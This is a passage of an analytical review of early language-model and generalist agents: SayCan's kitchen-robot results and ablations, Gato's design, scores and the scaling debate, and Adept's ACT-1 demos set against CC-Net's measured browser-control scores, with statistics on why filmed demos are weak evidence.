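The rates for each instruction family in the real kitchen work out to 80 correct plans and 59 successful executions in total, or 79% and 58%, slightly below the totals that Ahn and colleagues report. The reason is unclear because they don't give results for individual instructions with PaLM, but the difference is too small to affect any conclusion here.

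**Long-horizon instructions** need many skills in a row. The project's videos include a successful run of 8 steps, in which the robot throws away a can and brings a sponge, and another of 16 steps. Over the whole family, SayCan found the right plan for 11 of 15 instructions in each kitchen and carried out 7. With so few attempts, the margin of error is very wide. The Wilson interval for a success rate p measured on n attempts is

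(p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 7 of 15, p is 0.467 and z²/n is 0.256. The centre of the interval is (0.467 + 0.128) / 1.256 = 0.473, and the distance to each end is 1.96 × 0.144 / 1.256 = 0.225. The range is therefore about 25% to 70%. A robot that fails three long tasks out of four and one that completes more than two out of three are both compatible with this result. Pooling the two kitchens gives 14 of 30 and a range of 30% to 64%, but even this treats two runs of the same instruction as if they were independent.

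**Embodiment** had one of the lowest plan success rates, at 7 of 11 (64%). The same instruction needs different steps depending on whether the robot is at the table, at the counter or already holding the can. The prompt doesn't contain that information, so the system depends on the affordance scores for it. The April version used a weaker language model, FLAN, and had the same plan success rate. Ahn and colleagues attributed most of those failures to wrong affordance scores, which would explain why a better language model didn't help.

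The "nouns" family had the lowest execution rate in the real kitchen, 6 of 15, although its tasks are short. The SayCan paper suggested in April that nouns are harder than verbs because the robot must choose among 15 objects and five locations but only six actions.

### What changed in the real kitchen

SayCan planned about as well in the real kitchen as in the mock kitchen, but the robot's skills were less reliable. The robot successfully carried out about 88% of correct plans in the mock kitchen (75 of 85) and about 74% in the real kitchen (59 of 80).

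Of the seven instruction families, the structured instructions had the largest drop in execution. SayCan planned 14 of the 15 correctly in both kitchens, but it executed 13 in the mock kitchen and only 7 in the real one. If both kitchens were equally difficult, a gap at least this large would occur about one time in 20. The largest of several noisy differences also tends to overstate the true difference. The evidence for a drop across all 101 instructions is somewhat stronger, since chance alone would produce a 14-point gap about one time in 25.

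A smaller test in April had not shown an overall drop in performance from the mock kitchen to the real one. Ahn and colleagues ran 46 of the instructions in both kitchens with FLAN. The robot executed 65% of them in each, and they reported no significant loss of performance. The success rate on structured instructions had already fallen from 83% in the mock kitchen to 50% in the real one, but there were only six of these instructions.

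The two kitchens were also very similar, with the same robot, objects and set of locations. The 14-point drop came from a small change, and the drop would probably be larger in an unfamiliar kitchen.

Google Research's public showcase, *palm saycan*, presented the system more generously. It contrasted SayCan with typical robot demos, which perform one task in a constrained environment, and told visitors they could ask the robot for help and it could carry out the request in the real world. In a working kitchen, the robot carried out about three in five requests, and the people who suggested requests there knew what it could do.

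### How much each part contributed

To find out what the affordance scores added, the researchers removed them in two ways. In the first, the language model still ranked the skills, but the program simply took its favourite. In the second, which they call "generative", the model wrote a plan in its own words and a program replaced each step with the skill closest in meaning. The second set-up resembles the earlier zero-shot planners of Huang and colleagues. Both versions of the system went through these tests:

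| Set-up | Planned, FLAN (April) | Planned, PaLM (August) |
|---|---|---|
| SayCan, with affordance scores | 70% | 84% |
| Language model's ranking alone | 38% | 67% |
| Freely written plan, matched to skills | 43% | 74% |

According to the paper's introduction, this grounding in the robot's abilities "nearly doubles the performance over the non-grounded baselines". That fairly describes the April results against the first baseline, where plan success rose from 38% to 70%. Against the second baseline, it rose by about 60%. With PaLM, the improvement is much smaller. Plan success rose to 84% from 67% or 74%, depending on the baseline, which is a gain of about a quarter or a seventh.

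The results are more consistent when measured by errors. Adding affordance scores to the language model's ranking cut planning errors by about half with both models, from 62% to 30% with FLAN and from 33% to 16% with PaLM. Compared with the freely written plans, errors fell by nearly half with FLAN and by a little over a third with PaLM. The affordance scores still helped with PaLM, the better language model, but there were fewer mistakes to prevent.

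Affordance scores were most useful on the embodiment instructions, where the right step depended on where the robot was. FLAN's ranking alone produced a correct plan 18% of the time, compared with 64% when combined with affordance scores. Even PaLM's freely written plans were correct only 36% of the time.

Free writing beat the language model's own ranking. The April results suggest that a model that writes freely tends to put the steps in a more consistent order, but information is lost when a program matches those steps to the robot's skills. When a user who had just worked out asked for a drink and a snack to recover, the model wrote a sensible step, "find a drink", and the matching program turned it into "find a coke can". SayCan's model ranks the actual skills based on the whole request, and the robot brought water and an apple.

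Removing the language model hurt performance even more. When the researchers gave the instruction directly to the network that controls the arm, the robot got none of the requests right, because the network had learned only a fixed set of commands. Replacing the instruction with the most similar known command, or sequence of commands, raised the success rate to 9%, all on requests that needed a single skill. The language model also let users give requests in other languages without extra work. Ahn and colleagues tried three requests in each of English, Chinese, French and Spanish, and 11 of the 12 plans were correct, with the only error on the French request for help with a spill.

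Changing only the language model, from FLAN to PaLM, raised the same robot's plan success from 70% to 84% and its execution success from 61% to 74%. Google Research's *Towards Helpful Robots*, a blog post about the PaLM version, says that this reduced errors by 50%. That is about right for planning, where errors fell from 30% to 16%, but execution failures fell by only a third, from 39% to 26%.

Size doesn't fully explain why PaLM did better than FLAN. In tests of freely written plans without affordance scores, the largest PaLM model planned 74% of the instructions correctly, the 62-billion-parameter version 72%, and the smallest, with 8 billion parameters, 38%. FLAN, with 137 billion parameters, planned 43% correctly. A robot builder could have used the 62-billion-parameter PaLM with little apparent loss, though these tests didn't measure how well it would rank skills within the full system.

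### How plans and movements failed

Ahn and colleagues attribute 65% of the planning errors to the language model and 35% to the affordance scores. They reported exactly the same split in April, when the system had a weaker language model and made almost twice as many planning errors, so the split is best treated as approximate.

Most failures on long tasks in April came from stopping too early. For instance, the robot would bring one object and declare the task finished without fetching the second. The low affordance score for "done" makes this less likely. The program multiplies the model's score for "done" by 0.1, while most feasible skills have an affordance score near 1, so the robot stops only if the model rates "done" about ten times as likely as the next useful skill. If the model gives 0.90 to "done" and 0.05 to "find an apple", the products are 0.09 and about 0.05, and the robot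 stops without fetching the apple. In one successful run, a user wanted two sodas, and the affordance scores kept the robot from stopping after it delivered the first. Another plan, nine steps long, nearly ended at step five.

The April system also had trouble with negation, as in a request for something from the table that isn't an apple, and with indirect descriptions such as a drink with caffeine. It failed on some requests that were worded almost the same as ones it handled. It produced a correct plan for "How would you throw away the jalapeno chips" but failed when the same question left out "the". It succeeded when asked to "grasp" a coke can but not when asked to put one in its gripper. Each of these results comes from a single recorded trial per kitchen, so an unlucky affordance score could have caused some of them.

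The August version can use chain-of-thought prompting for requests that need more reasoning. The model first writes an explanation of what the user wants, and SayCan then ranks skills with that explanation in the prompt. In one exemplar, the user asks for something that isn't a fruit, and the explanation names an energy bar. Ahn and colleagues illustrate this method with examples of successful plans, which show that it can work but not how often.

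SayCan can also fail when a movement goes wrong. If the gripper misses a can, the language model may not be told, so the plan can list the can as picked up while the gripper is empty. If the score for putting things down is always 1, it won't reflect the mistake, and the robot could finish without delivering anything. A follow-up system, Inner Monologue, addressed this by reporting successes and failures to the language model in words.

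Ahn and colleagues name the range and quality of the skills as the main bottleneck. The error counts only partly support this. In the mock kitchen, 16 instructions failed because of a wrong plan and 10 because the robot couldn't carry out a correct one. In the real kitchen, each cause accounted for roughly 20 failures. But the researchers had already removed the skills that worked poorly, so these counts understate how often the robot would fail to carry out a correct plan with the full library.

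### Adding a drawer

Adding a skill to SayCan requires a policy that performs it, an affordance function that predicts its success, a natural-sounding name for the menu of skills and an example of its use in the prompt. The language model needs no further training. In one experiment, the researchers brought back drawer handling, one of the weaker skills. They added skills for going to the drawers and opening and closing them, along with three short examples, including one for restocking two bottles of orange juice.

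This was enough for SayCan to produce a correct plan for all 21 drawer queries. Ahn and colleagues also describe a harder case, in which a user asks for a bag of chips from the drawer. SayCan worked out that the robot, which has only one arm, had to take the bag out, put it on the counter, close the drawer and then pick the bag up again.

The arm was much less successful and completed only a third of the 21 queries. In most failures, the robot either didn't open the drawer wide enough to put anything in or didn't close it completely. It hid a can of 7Up in the drawer 83% of the time and restocked a can of Coke 17% of the time. When asked to restock both a Coke and a Pepsi, it planned correctly every time but never completed the task.

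## Gato: one network for 604 tasks, and the dispute over what it showed

SayCan uses a language model to choose the robot's next skill and separate networks to carry it out. Gato, which DeepMind presented in May 2022, uses a single network with the same weights to move a robot arm, play Atari games, caption pictures and hold simple conversations. In *A Generalist Agent*, Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022) report that Gato reached at least half of a specialist's score on more than 450 simulated tasks.

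DeepMind trained Gato from scratch, mostly on recordings of other programs' actions, rather than adding tools to a pre-trained language model. Plain text made up only 6.7% of the training mix. People discussed Gato alongside language models because it is a transformer, the same type of network as GPT-3, and it picks actions the way GPT-3 writes text, by predicting the next token. One of its creators took it as a sign that scale was now the main obstacle to human-level AI, which started a public argument.

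### One sequence for words, pictures and movements

A transformer reads a sequence of tokens, so Reed and colleagues had to turn every kind of data into that form:

- Text becomes word pieces, each with a number below 32,000.
- An image becomes a row of patches of 16 by 16 pixels. A small network turns each patch into a list of numbers that the transformer can read.
- A button press becomes an integer from 0 to 1,023.
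- A continuous quantity, such as a joint angle or the turning force of a motor, goes into one of 1,024 bins, numbered from 32,000 to 33,023.

Joint readings can be large, so a formula first squeezes each reading x into the range from −1 to 1:

F(x) = sgn(x) · log(100|x| + 1) / log(100 · 256 + 1)

A reading of 0.5 becomes 0.387, which falls in bin 710 and turns into token 32,710. The formula represents small readings more precisely than large ones. It spreads values from 0 to 0.05 over about 90 bins, but values from 0.50 to 0.55 over about 5. Motor commands already lie between −1 and 1, so they skip the formula.

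For each moment, the sequence lists what the agent observed, then a separator, then what it did. In an Atari game, that means the patches of the screen followed by a button press. Training minimises

L = −Σ m_l log p(s_l | s_1, …, s_{l−1})

where s_l is the token at position l, and m_l is 1 for text and actions and 0 for everything else. The network therefore learns to give a high probability to the recorded action, but it never has to predict what the screen or camera will show next.

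To act, Gato generates the tokens of one action, a program converts them into a button press or a motor command, and the game or robot returns a new observation. Gato has about 1.2 billion parameters, less than a hundredth as many as GPT-3. Training took about four days and covered roughly 520 billion tokens.

### Copying specialists

The 604 tasks consist of 596 control tasks and eight datasets of text or of images with text. Control tasks made up 85% of the training mix. For most of them, the researchers first trained a specialist agent by reinforcement learning and recorded its attempts. They found it effective to keep only attempts that earned at least 80% of the specialist's best sustained score. Gato then learned by behaviour cloning, with no trial and error of its own.

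The collection is less varied than 604 sounds. Two-thirds of the control tasks fall into three groups: 254 are from DeepMind Lab, a set of three-dimensional worlds seen from a first-person view; 110 are from four versions of the same suite of simulated physics problems; and 38 involve walking or hopping bodies with different limbs removed.

Many of Gato's tasks use the same body and controls, and the model receives no task label. The researchers instead identified the task by putting a demonstration in the prompt, usually recorded from a program rather than a person. During training, a quarter of the sequences began with part of another episode by the same demonstrator on the same task. Half of those parts came from the end of the episode, which often shows the goal. In the tests, Gato received the first 1,024 tokens of a successful demonstration.

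Prompting Gato with a demonstration resembles few-shot prompting, but the demonstration only indicates which of its training tasks Gato should perform. When Reed and colleagues prompted it with demonstrations from environments outside its training data, it did not do significantly better than without a prompt.

### Scores against the specialists

Reed and colleagues measured each simulated task on a scale where 0% is the score of an agent acting at random and 100% is that of the specialist:

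score = 100 × (Gato − random) / (specialist − random)

Gato scores 50% on a task if it earns 110 points where random play earns 20 and the specialist earns 200. The researchers ran Gato 50 times on each task and averaged the results. It passed 50% on more than 450 tasks, or about three in four of the 595 simulated tasks, which are the proper comparison. The researchers instead compared it with the total of 604, which also includes the eight text and image datasets and a real robot.

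| Domain | What the agent does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| BabyAI | Follows written instructions in a grid world | 93.2% |
| DeepMind Lab | Explores 3D worlds | 91.4% |
| Meta-World | Handles objects with a simulated arm | 87.0% |
| Manipulation Playground | Does four tasks with another simulated arm | 83.8% |
| Sokoban | Pushes boxes to targets | 68.0% |
| Control Suite, from measurements | Solves physics problems | 63.6% |
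| Modular RL | Moves bodies with varying limbs | 62.9% |
| Procgen | Plays games with generated levels | 60.8% |
| Block stacking, simulated | Stacks a red block on a blue one | 58.0% |
| Atari, extended set | Plays 28 further games | 57.8% |
| Atari, standard set | Plays 51 games | 30.9% |
| Control Suite, from images | Solves physics problems | 26.3% |

The paper's "expert score" depends on how good the expert was. In DeepMind Lab, the expert was an agent that had trained on 18 levels, and the researchers then recorded it playing 237 others. Gato's 91.4% shows that it copied this agent well, but not how close either came to the best possible play.

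The two Control Suite rows suggest that Gato did much worse when it worked from pictures instead of exact physical measurements. The two sets of tasks are nearly the same size, but the researchers used different specialists for them, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable.

On Atari, Gato matched or beat the average human score in 23 of the 51 standard games and more than doubled it in 11. A network of the same size trained only on Atari beat the average human in 44. In the other seven games, the specialist agents that produced the training data had also scored below the human average.

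Because it was trained on all its tasks together, Gato reached human-level play in 21 fewer games than the Atari network. Reed and colleagues take the gap as a sign that a larger Gato might do better. That is plausible, but the Atari network also had a simpler job and trained only on these games, which made up less than a tenth of Gato's training data.

### Stacking blocks, describing pictures and chatting

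In the real-world test, a robot arm had 20 seconds to stack a red block on a blue one while ignoring a green one. Each set of three blocks had awkward shapes. With shapes absent from the training data, Gato succeeded in 50.2% of 1,000 attempts, compared with 49% for an earlier system trained by behaviour cloning on this task alone. That difference is within the margin of error of about 3 points. Gato's success rate ranged from 24.5% on the hardest set to 76.5% on the easiest.

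When the training data included the test shapes, the rates rose to 75.6% for Gato and 74.6% for the specialist, according to the journal version of *A Generalist Agent* (2022). These averages were close, but the two differed widely on some sets of shapes. Gato succeeded 58% of the time on one set, compared with 75.6% for the specialist, and 95.1% on another, compared with 78.3%. Reed and colleagues ran this test with an earlier design of the network, so the 25-point difference between seen and unseen shapes may not be due to the shapes alone. The specialist's rate fell by about as much, though, which suggests that unfamiliar shapes caused most of the drop.

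Although Gato also does hundreds of other tasks, it was no worse at stacking than a system built for stacking. In Atari games, it did worse than specialized systems.

Reed and colleagues call Gato's language abilities rudimentary and give no scores for them. Its captions were often wrong. The paper prints the first three captions generated for each of several pictures. The three for one picture, at most one of which can be right, describe a group of people next to a big horse, a tan horse holding a cloth, and two horses lying on their sides. The printed conversations are hand-picked, and the researchers say Gato's replies were usually relevant but often superficial or false.

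### Tasks that Gato had not practised

Breadth is the number of practised tasks a system can do. Generalisation is how well it does on tasks or in conditions that its training didn't cover. A system can have great breadth and still generalise poorly. One way for a broad system to generalise is transfer, where practice on one task makes another easier to learn.

To test for transfer, Reed and colleagues removed four tasks from the training data and fine-tuned the network on each of them, using between 1 and 1,000 recorded episodes. They compared a network pre-trained on all the remaining data with networks pre-trained only on data from the same domain, only on text and images, or not at all. To save computing power, they used a version with 364 million parameters, less than a third of Gato's size.

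| Held-out task | Adding other domains to same-domain data | Text and images alone |
|---|---|---|
| Swinging a pole upright on a moving cart | Helped | No benefit |
| Assembling parts with a simulated arm | Helped a little | Worse than no pre-training |
| Collecting apples in the right order in a 3D world | No visible benefit | Helped |
| Boxing, an Atari game | No benefit; no pre-training seemed best | No benefit; no pre-training seemed best |

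The apple task shows how transfer can work between very different kinds of data. Its 3D world looks somewhat like a photograph, and the researchers suggest that training on image descriptions helped the network interpret it. But pre-training on DeepMind Lab alone brought the score close to the maximum of 19, which left little room for the other domains to improve it. Atari's Boxing looks unlike anything else in the data, which may be why pre-training did not help there.

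Even the successes are modest, because the training data included tasks closely related to each held-out task, and the network still needed fine-tuning on recordings of the new task. The final figures are also a little high, because the researchers evaluated the network repeatedly during fine-tuning and reported its best smoothed score.

The robot arm gave better results. After fine-tuning on 10 episodes with the test shapes, the full-size Gato matched the agent that had supplied them, and with 100 or 1,000 episodes it outperformed that agent. The researchers also changed the goal from red on blue to blue on green. They fine-tuned Gato on some simulated demonstrations and 500 human ones, which took 2 hours and 45 minutes to record on the real robot. Gato then succeeded 60% of the time, while a network trained from scratch on the new task succeeded once in 200 attempts.

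Pre-training helped a lot, but it included hundreds of thousands of episodes of stacking red on blue. A further experiment in the simulator, with the smaller network, suggests that the benefit came from those episodes. The version pre-trained only on stacking did best overall. A version pre-trained only on the Control Suite beat the one trained on everything, both without fine-tuning and with a lot of it. Games, text and pictures seem not to have helped the arm at this network size, and may have hurt its performance.

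### Short memory and a size set by the robot

Gato can take in 1,024 tokens at a time. One picture can use more than a hundred, so in some environments its input covers only a few moments of the past. The stacking robot has two cameras, whose images take 64 tokens each per step. Even without joint readings and actions, 1,024 tokens would hold only eight steps, or 0.4 seconds of a 20-second attempt.

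A demonstration has to fit into the same context. Reed and colleagues say this is why Gato needs fine-tuning, since the few steps that fit don't provide enough information to learn a new task from the prompt. A longer context would have required much more computation. A standard transformer compares each token with every other, so doubling the context length quadruples that part of the work.

The robot also limited the network's size. It needed a new command every 0.05 seconds, and the 1.2-billion-parameter network took about 0.01 seconds too long on the available hardware, even after the researchers cut its context to a single step.

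*A Generalist Agent* also reports results for smaller versions of Gato, with 79 million and 364 million parameters. Average scores on the training tasks rose with each increase in size, and larger networks generally needed fewer episodes to adapt to new block shapes. But the experiments on the four held-out tasks used only one network size. They therefore can't show whether the weak transfer from other domains would improve with scale, which was the main question in the public dispute.

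### "The Game is Over!"

The dispute began with an opinion piece of 13 May 2022 in which The Next Web (2022) called Gato no more viable as a route to artificial general intelligence (AGI) than a virtual assistant such as Alexa. AGI here means AI at least as capable and wide-ranging as human intelligence. Nando de Freitas, a research director at DeepMind and one of Gato's creators, answered on Twitter the next day: "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!" The Next Web's *DeepMind researcher claims new Gato AI could lead to AGI* reproduces his thread. His argument comes down to three premises:

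1. Large networks can already learn what general intelligence needs, including how to create and use symbols.
2. The problems that remain are problems of scale.
3. Solving those problems will deliver AGI.

Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of deep learning, rejected all three in *The New Science of Alt Intelligence*. He uses "Alt Intelligence" to mean the attempt to replace human-like intelligence with massive amounts of data. He considers it a legitimate line of research but objects to the confidence that it will be enough.

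Marcus's main example on symbols is DALL-E 2, an image generator that failed to draw "a red cube on top of a blue cube". A system that can handle symbols should be able to combine familiar words in any order. Gato's robot arm did put red blocks on blue ones about half the time, but that was the only arrangement in its stacking data, and switching to blue on green took hundreds of new demonstrations. This fits his view that such networks lack a flexible idea of "on top of", but it isn't strong evidence, since nobody had trained Gato to stack blocks from worded instructions.

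Whether the premise about scale holds depends on what counts as scale. De Freitas's list includes bigger, safer and more efficient models, faster output, better memory, more kinds of input and "innovative data". Marcus acknowledges that de Freitas doesn't think size alone is enough. This broad definition makes the premise more plausible but less informative. If an entirely new kind of network fixed Gato's short memory, for example, de Freitas could count it as a success for scaling, while a critic could count it as the new idea that scaling had lacked.

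Marcus replies that models had grown from millions of parameters to trillions and still made the kinds of errors that critics of neural networks described in 1988. He describes Gato as "moments of brilliance coupled with absolute discomprehension". His examples show that these errors occur, but not how often or whether they become rarer as models grow, so they aren't enough to judge whether scale helps. Gato was also small for its time. Reed and colleagues measured the effect of size, but mainly on tasks the model had been trained on, where improvement is easiest.

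The step from there to AGI has the least support. De Freitas appeals to Richard Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson*, which argues that general methods using more computation have tended to beat methods built on human knowledge. Marcus accepts much of this history but doubts that it predicts what will happen next, because success on some problems doesn't guarantee success on all of them. He adds that web browsers and spreadsheets still depend on knowledge that programmers coded by hand. These examples show that other methods remain useful, but not that scaling would fail.

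Some of Gato's developers were less confident than de Freitas. When MIT Technology Review asked two of them, Jackie Kay and Scott Reed, whether Gato was heading towards AGI, neither would say, and Kay compared the question to predicting the stock market (*The hype around DeepMind's new AI model misses what's actually cool*). The Decoder's *Scaling Uber Alles* reports that Yann LeCun, then Meta's AI chief, thought that several obstacles remained and that nobody knew how to overcome them.

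### Breadth without much transfer

Others took a position between de Freitas and Marcus, accepting that Gato was unusually broad but seeing little sign that it could generalise. Murray Shanahan, a senior scientist at DeepMind, wrote "Maybe scaling is enough. Maybe", according to The Decoder's *Is Gato a precursor for general artificial intelligence*, but saw little in Gato to suggest that scaling alone would lead to human-level generalisation. Jacob Andreas of MIT told MIT Technology Review that doing many things is very different from adapting to tasks unlike those in training. He also thought that larger models would still lack lifelong learning, the ability to learn a fact once and apply it in every later decision.

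The Next Web compared Gato to a console that stores 600 games, rather than one game that can be played in 600 ways. It also called Gato a bundle of narrow models, which is wrong because all the tasks share the same weights. The console comparison describes Gato's performance better than its design, because Gato does well on tasks it was trained on but needs new recorded examples for anything else.

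O'Reilly's *Scaling False Peaks* is more generous, saying that Gato achieved its stated aim of showing that one agent can do many tasks and learn more with little extra data. The first claim is well supported. The second holds for new block shapes, where 10 episodes were enough, but not for Boxing, where pre-training didn't help.

*Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop* (2022), a review of research on agents with real or simulated bodies, concludes that Gato "does not fully benefit from a shared framework". That seems about right. Gato did show some transfer, since other domains helped with the pole and, slightly, with assembly. But the gains were small and depended on the task, and most of what Gato could reuse came from tasks very similar to the new one.

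### What later generalist agents add

*RoboCat*, a 2023 paper on an agent for many kinds of robot arm, compares the agent with single-task systems trained on the same data for each task. RoboCat did better on the vast majority of its training tasks, and its advantage was significant on real robots, where data was scarce. A much smaller version stacked blocks about as well in simulation but was far less successful on harder tasks. These results support de Freitas's second premise, that scale helps, within robotics. They don't show that training on games or text helps an agent control a robot arm, because the shared training that produced the gain was on robotics data.

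Later developers also moved away from Gato's method of training from scratch. *Making Universal Policies Universal* (2025) still describes Gato as the agent with the most diverse set of decision-making tasks, but calls training from scratch a bottleneck because it takes so much computing power. It notes that researchers have begun building on pre-trained models that handle both text and images.

GEA, the Generalist Embodied Agent, is built this way. It controls robots, navigates buildings, plays video games and operates apps. *From Multimodal LLMs to Generalist Embodied Agents* (2024) reports that it picked up objects successfully 83% of the time in simulated rooms it had not seen, more than a system trained by reinforcement learning with direct access to the simulator's data. This is evidence that GEA can generalise to new rooms, but the test did not cover new kinds of task.

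GEA's developers found that imitation alone produced a capable agent that rarely recovered from its mistakes. According to *OmniActor* (2025), a paper on another agent for both screens and robots, they combined imitation with reinforcement learning. The weakness of imitation alone counts against the Gato paper's conclusion that scaling up and refining "this same basic approach" would lead to a useful general-purpose agent. It is consistent with de Freitas's broader premise, because his list of scaling problems included learning from both recordings and live practice. The GEA paper also gives more support for mixing domains than Gato's results did. It concludes that training on data from several domains was important for building a generalist agent, which supports the call for more varied data in de Freitas's second premise.

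*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) is relevant to the first premise, that large networks already learn what general intelligence needs. It defines a generalist agent as one that can acquire reusable knowledge of objects, physics and the consequences of actions, and adapt that knowledge to new environments. By this definition, the number of tasks an agent has practised matters little. The paper proposes that agents may benefit from learning to predict what will happen next in their environment, which Gato was not trained to do.

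## ACT-1: a browser agent known only from demos

The start-up Adept presented ACT-1, short for Action Transformer, on a web page of short videos with no scores, whereas DeepMind published scores for hundreds of Gato's tasks. Adept had introduced itself in April 2022 with about $65 million in funding and several former researchers from Google, DeepMind and Meta. According to The Decoder's *Startup Adept shows off universal AI software control via text input*, co-founder Ashish Vaswani was the lead author of the paper that introduced the transformer.

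Through its Chrome extension, ACT-1 received what Adept called a custom "rendering" of the visible part of the page, meant to work across different websites. Adept didn't explain whether this was text, an image or both. ACT-1 acted through the interface elements on the page and could click a button, type in a box or scroll. WebGPT had a similar loop of observing and acting, but it could only search, read and quote, while ACT-1 could also fill in forms, change records and send messages.

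### Six demos

In the best-known video, a user asks for a house in Houston for a family of four with a budget of $600,000. Spiria's *ACT-1, your new AI assistant* (2022) describes how ACT-1 goes to the property site Redfin and adjusts the search settings until a matching result appears. The request doesn't mention bedrooms or floor space, so the model has to infer what would suit four people.

The second demo uses Salesforce, where companies keep customer records. Adept said that a task of ten or more clicks now took one sentence. In the third, ACT-1 works in a spreadsheet and infers from context what the user wants. In the fourth, ACT-1 looks for a refrigerator under $1,000 on Craigslist, a classified ads site, and then contacts the seller through Gmail. This is the riskiest of the six demos because a user can't take back an email to a stranger the way they can undo a wrong search setting.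 In the fifth, ACT-1 answers a spoken question by looking up the fact on Wikipedia.

In the last demo, the user asks for a new spreadsheet column, and ACT-1 creates one with an error. The user types a hint about the right function, and ACT-1 corrects the column. Adept concluded that the model was "highly coachable" and became more useful with each interaction. The video shows only that ACT-1 could follow a correction. To show that it had learned something, Adept would have had to give it a similar task later, without the hint.

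The correction also required the user to notice the error and know how to fix it. Adept advertised ACT-1 as a help with tasks people don't know how to do, where they are least likely to spot a mistake. A commentary on Adept in the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge raised this problem at the time. Users who can't do a task themselves must trust the result blindly or not use the tool, while those who can may end up redoing the work.

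### What Adept left out

Adept published no success rates, list of test tasks, or count of attempts. It showed no task that ACT-1 failed to complete, and the spreadsheet error is the only mistake it described. It also didn't disclose the model's size or training data, so outsiders couldn't tell whether ACT-1 had been trained to use Redfin and Salesforce.

The company said it had sped up the videos to make them easier to watch, but it didn't say by how much. It acknowledged that ACT-1 "doesn't know how to do everything" and promised a technical post with much more detail.

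Adept doesn't seem to have published that post. None of the ten posts that followed the ACT-1 announcement on Adept's blog, up to August 2024, has a title that fits, and a separate list of the company's research posts doesn't include one either. Adept could have shared the details in some other form, but the public evidence for ACT-1 hasn't changed since September 2022.

### How little one filmed success proves

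Suppose an agent completes a task with probability p, and its developers record up to k attempts and publish one that worked. If the attempts are independent, the chance that they get a video to publish is

1 − (1 − p)^k

| Agent's real success rate | Chance of a video from 1 take | From up to 5 takes | From up to 20 takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 41% | 88% |
| 30% | 30% | 83% | 99.9% |
| 60% | 60% | 99% | Almost 100% |
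| 95% | 95% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

With a single take, the agent that works 95% of the time is 9.5 times as likely to succeed as the one that works 10% of the time, so a video of a success is some evidence of reliability. With 20 takes, the more reliable agent is only about 1.1 times as likely to succeed at least once, so the video is almost no evidence of which agent made it.

Six demos could have been much more informative than one. If Adept had filmed each task once and published whatever happened, an agent with the same success rate p on every task would have completed all six with probability p⁶. That is under 5% for any rate below about 61%, so six successful first takes would have been decent evidence that ACT-1 worked more often than not on tasks of this kind. If the developers allowed themselves ten takes per task, however, the chance of a full set from an agent that fails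 seven times in ten is

(1 − 0.7¹⁰)⁶ ≈ 0.84

Adept didn't say how many takes it recorded. It may have discarded none, but the videos would look the same if it had discarded some.

Developers can also select which tasks to show. If a team tries 50 kinds of request and films the six that work best, the agent could be reliable at those six and very bad at most of the others. Repeating the same six tasks wouldn't reveal this, so testers would have to choose the tasks before the test and report every result.

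In ACT-1's defense, a demo needs only one success to prove that something is possible, and Adept called the videos a "capability preview". David Luan, Adept's co-founder and then its chief executive, later said that the core question behind ACT-1 was whether one could teach a large model to operate a computer at all, and that Adept was among the first to show it. A few real successes are the right kind of evidence for that question, though the evidence would be stronger if Adept had described the training data.

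But Adept went further, writing that it was making great progress towards a system able to do "arbitrary things on a computer" and predicting that within a few years people would do most of their computing through natural language. Both claims depend on such a system being broad and dependable, and six successes chosen by its makers are little evidence of that. Luan made a similar point about self-driving cars in an early-2024 podcast interview, Latent Space's *Why Google failed to make GPT-3*, when he said that filming a car on a highway on a sunny day "doesn't prove anything anymore".

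### Computer control with scores

Seven months before ACT-1, Humphreys, Raposo and colleagues at DeepMind measured how well their agent, CC-Net, could use a web browser. In *A Data-Driven Approach for Learning to Control Computers* (2022), they tested it on the 104 tasks of MiniWoB++. Each task is a small web page with a written instruction to, for example, click a certain button, forward an email or book a flight, and a program checks the result.

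Unlike WebGPT and ReAct, CC-Net doesn't build on a model pre-trained on large amounts of text, so it isn't a language-model agent in the same sense. It has a vocabulary of 370 words and a limited way of handling others. At each step it receives the instruction, a small image of the screen and a list of the page's elements taken from the DOM, the browser's internal description of the page. It chooses among ten types of action: seven for the mouse, two for the keyboard and one that does nothing. The test environment also gives it any text it may need to type.

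The researchers collected more than 2.4 million demonstrations from 77 people, about 6,300 hours of work. That is around 23,000 demonstrations per task, each lasting less than ten seconds on average, so the tasks were small. The researchers trained CC-Net on this data with behaviour cloning and reinforcement learning at the same time.

Averaged over all the tasks, CC-Net scored about as well as people did. The average hides some large differences, as this selection shows (the maximum score is 1):

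| Task | People | CC-Net | Behaviour cloning alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click a named button | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Use a search engine | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.15 |
| Book a flight | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.00 |
| Copy and paste, harder version | 0.94 | 0.63 | 0.01 |
| Find and delete a file in a Unix terminal | 0.88 | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| Repeat a sequence of button presses | 0.62 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Catch moving items | 0.18 | 0.88 | 0.13 |

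Humphreys and colleagues could explain some of these results. CC-Net often missed a button in the sequence it had to repeat because it sampled the screen only about twice a second. People did badly on the moving items, most likely because their network connection delayed their mouse movements. The researchers couldn't explain why CC-Net failed in the terminal, since it could do related typing tasks. A set of six videos could easily have left out both tasks on which CC-Net scored zero.

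CC-Net's performance depended heavily on the amount of human data. With a thousandth of theData, about six hours, it did no significantly better than with reinforcement learning alone, and its scores kept rising up to the full dataset. An earlier attempt at such tasks had used only 17 hours. It would therefore be useful to know how many demonstrations Adept had collected, and how many came from the websites in its videos.

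CC-Net also depended heavily on the list of page elements. Its performance fell by 75% without the list, and by less without the image. In another test, the researchers had the agent act on page elements directly, somewhat as ACT-1 did, instead of moving a mouse. It did worse, partly because it could no longer drag things or click on a particular spot in a drawing. The researchers hadn't tuned the agent for this set-up, and ACT-1 may have had ways around these limits.

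The MiniWoB++ scores don't show how CC-Net would do on an unfamiliar website, because it was tested on the same 104 tasks it trained on. It can't have memorised the answers, since the details varied and booking a flight alone has more than 1.9 billion variants. Humphreys and colleagues also acknowledge that scripted instructions with exact success conditions leave out the difficulty of working out what a person wants, which the Houston request at least touches on. ACT-1 worked on real websites, but its success rate is unknown, and CC-Net's success rates are known only for very simple pages. We therefore can't use the two to estimate how often an agent of 2022 would have finished real work on the web.

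### From ACT-1 to Amazon

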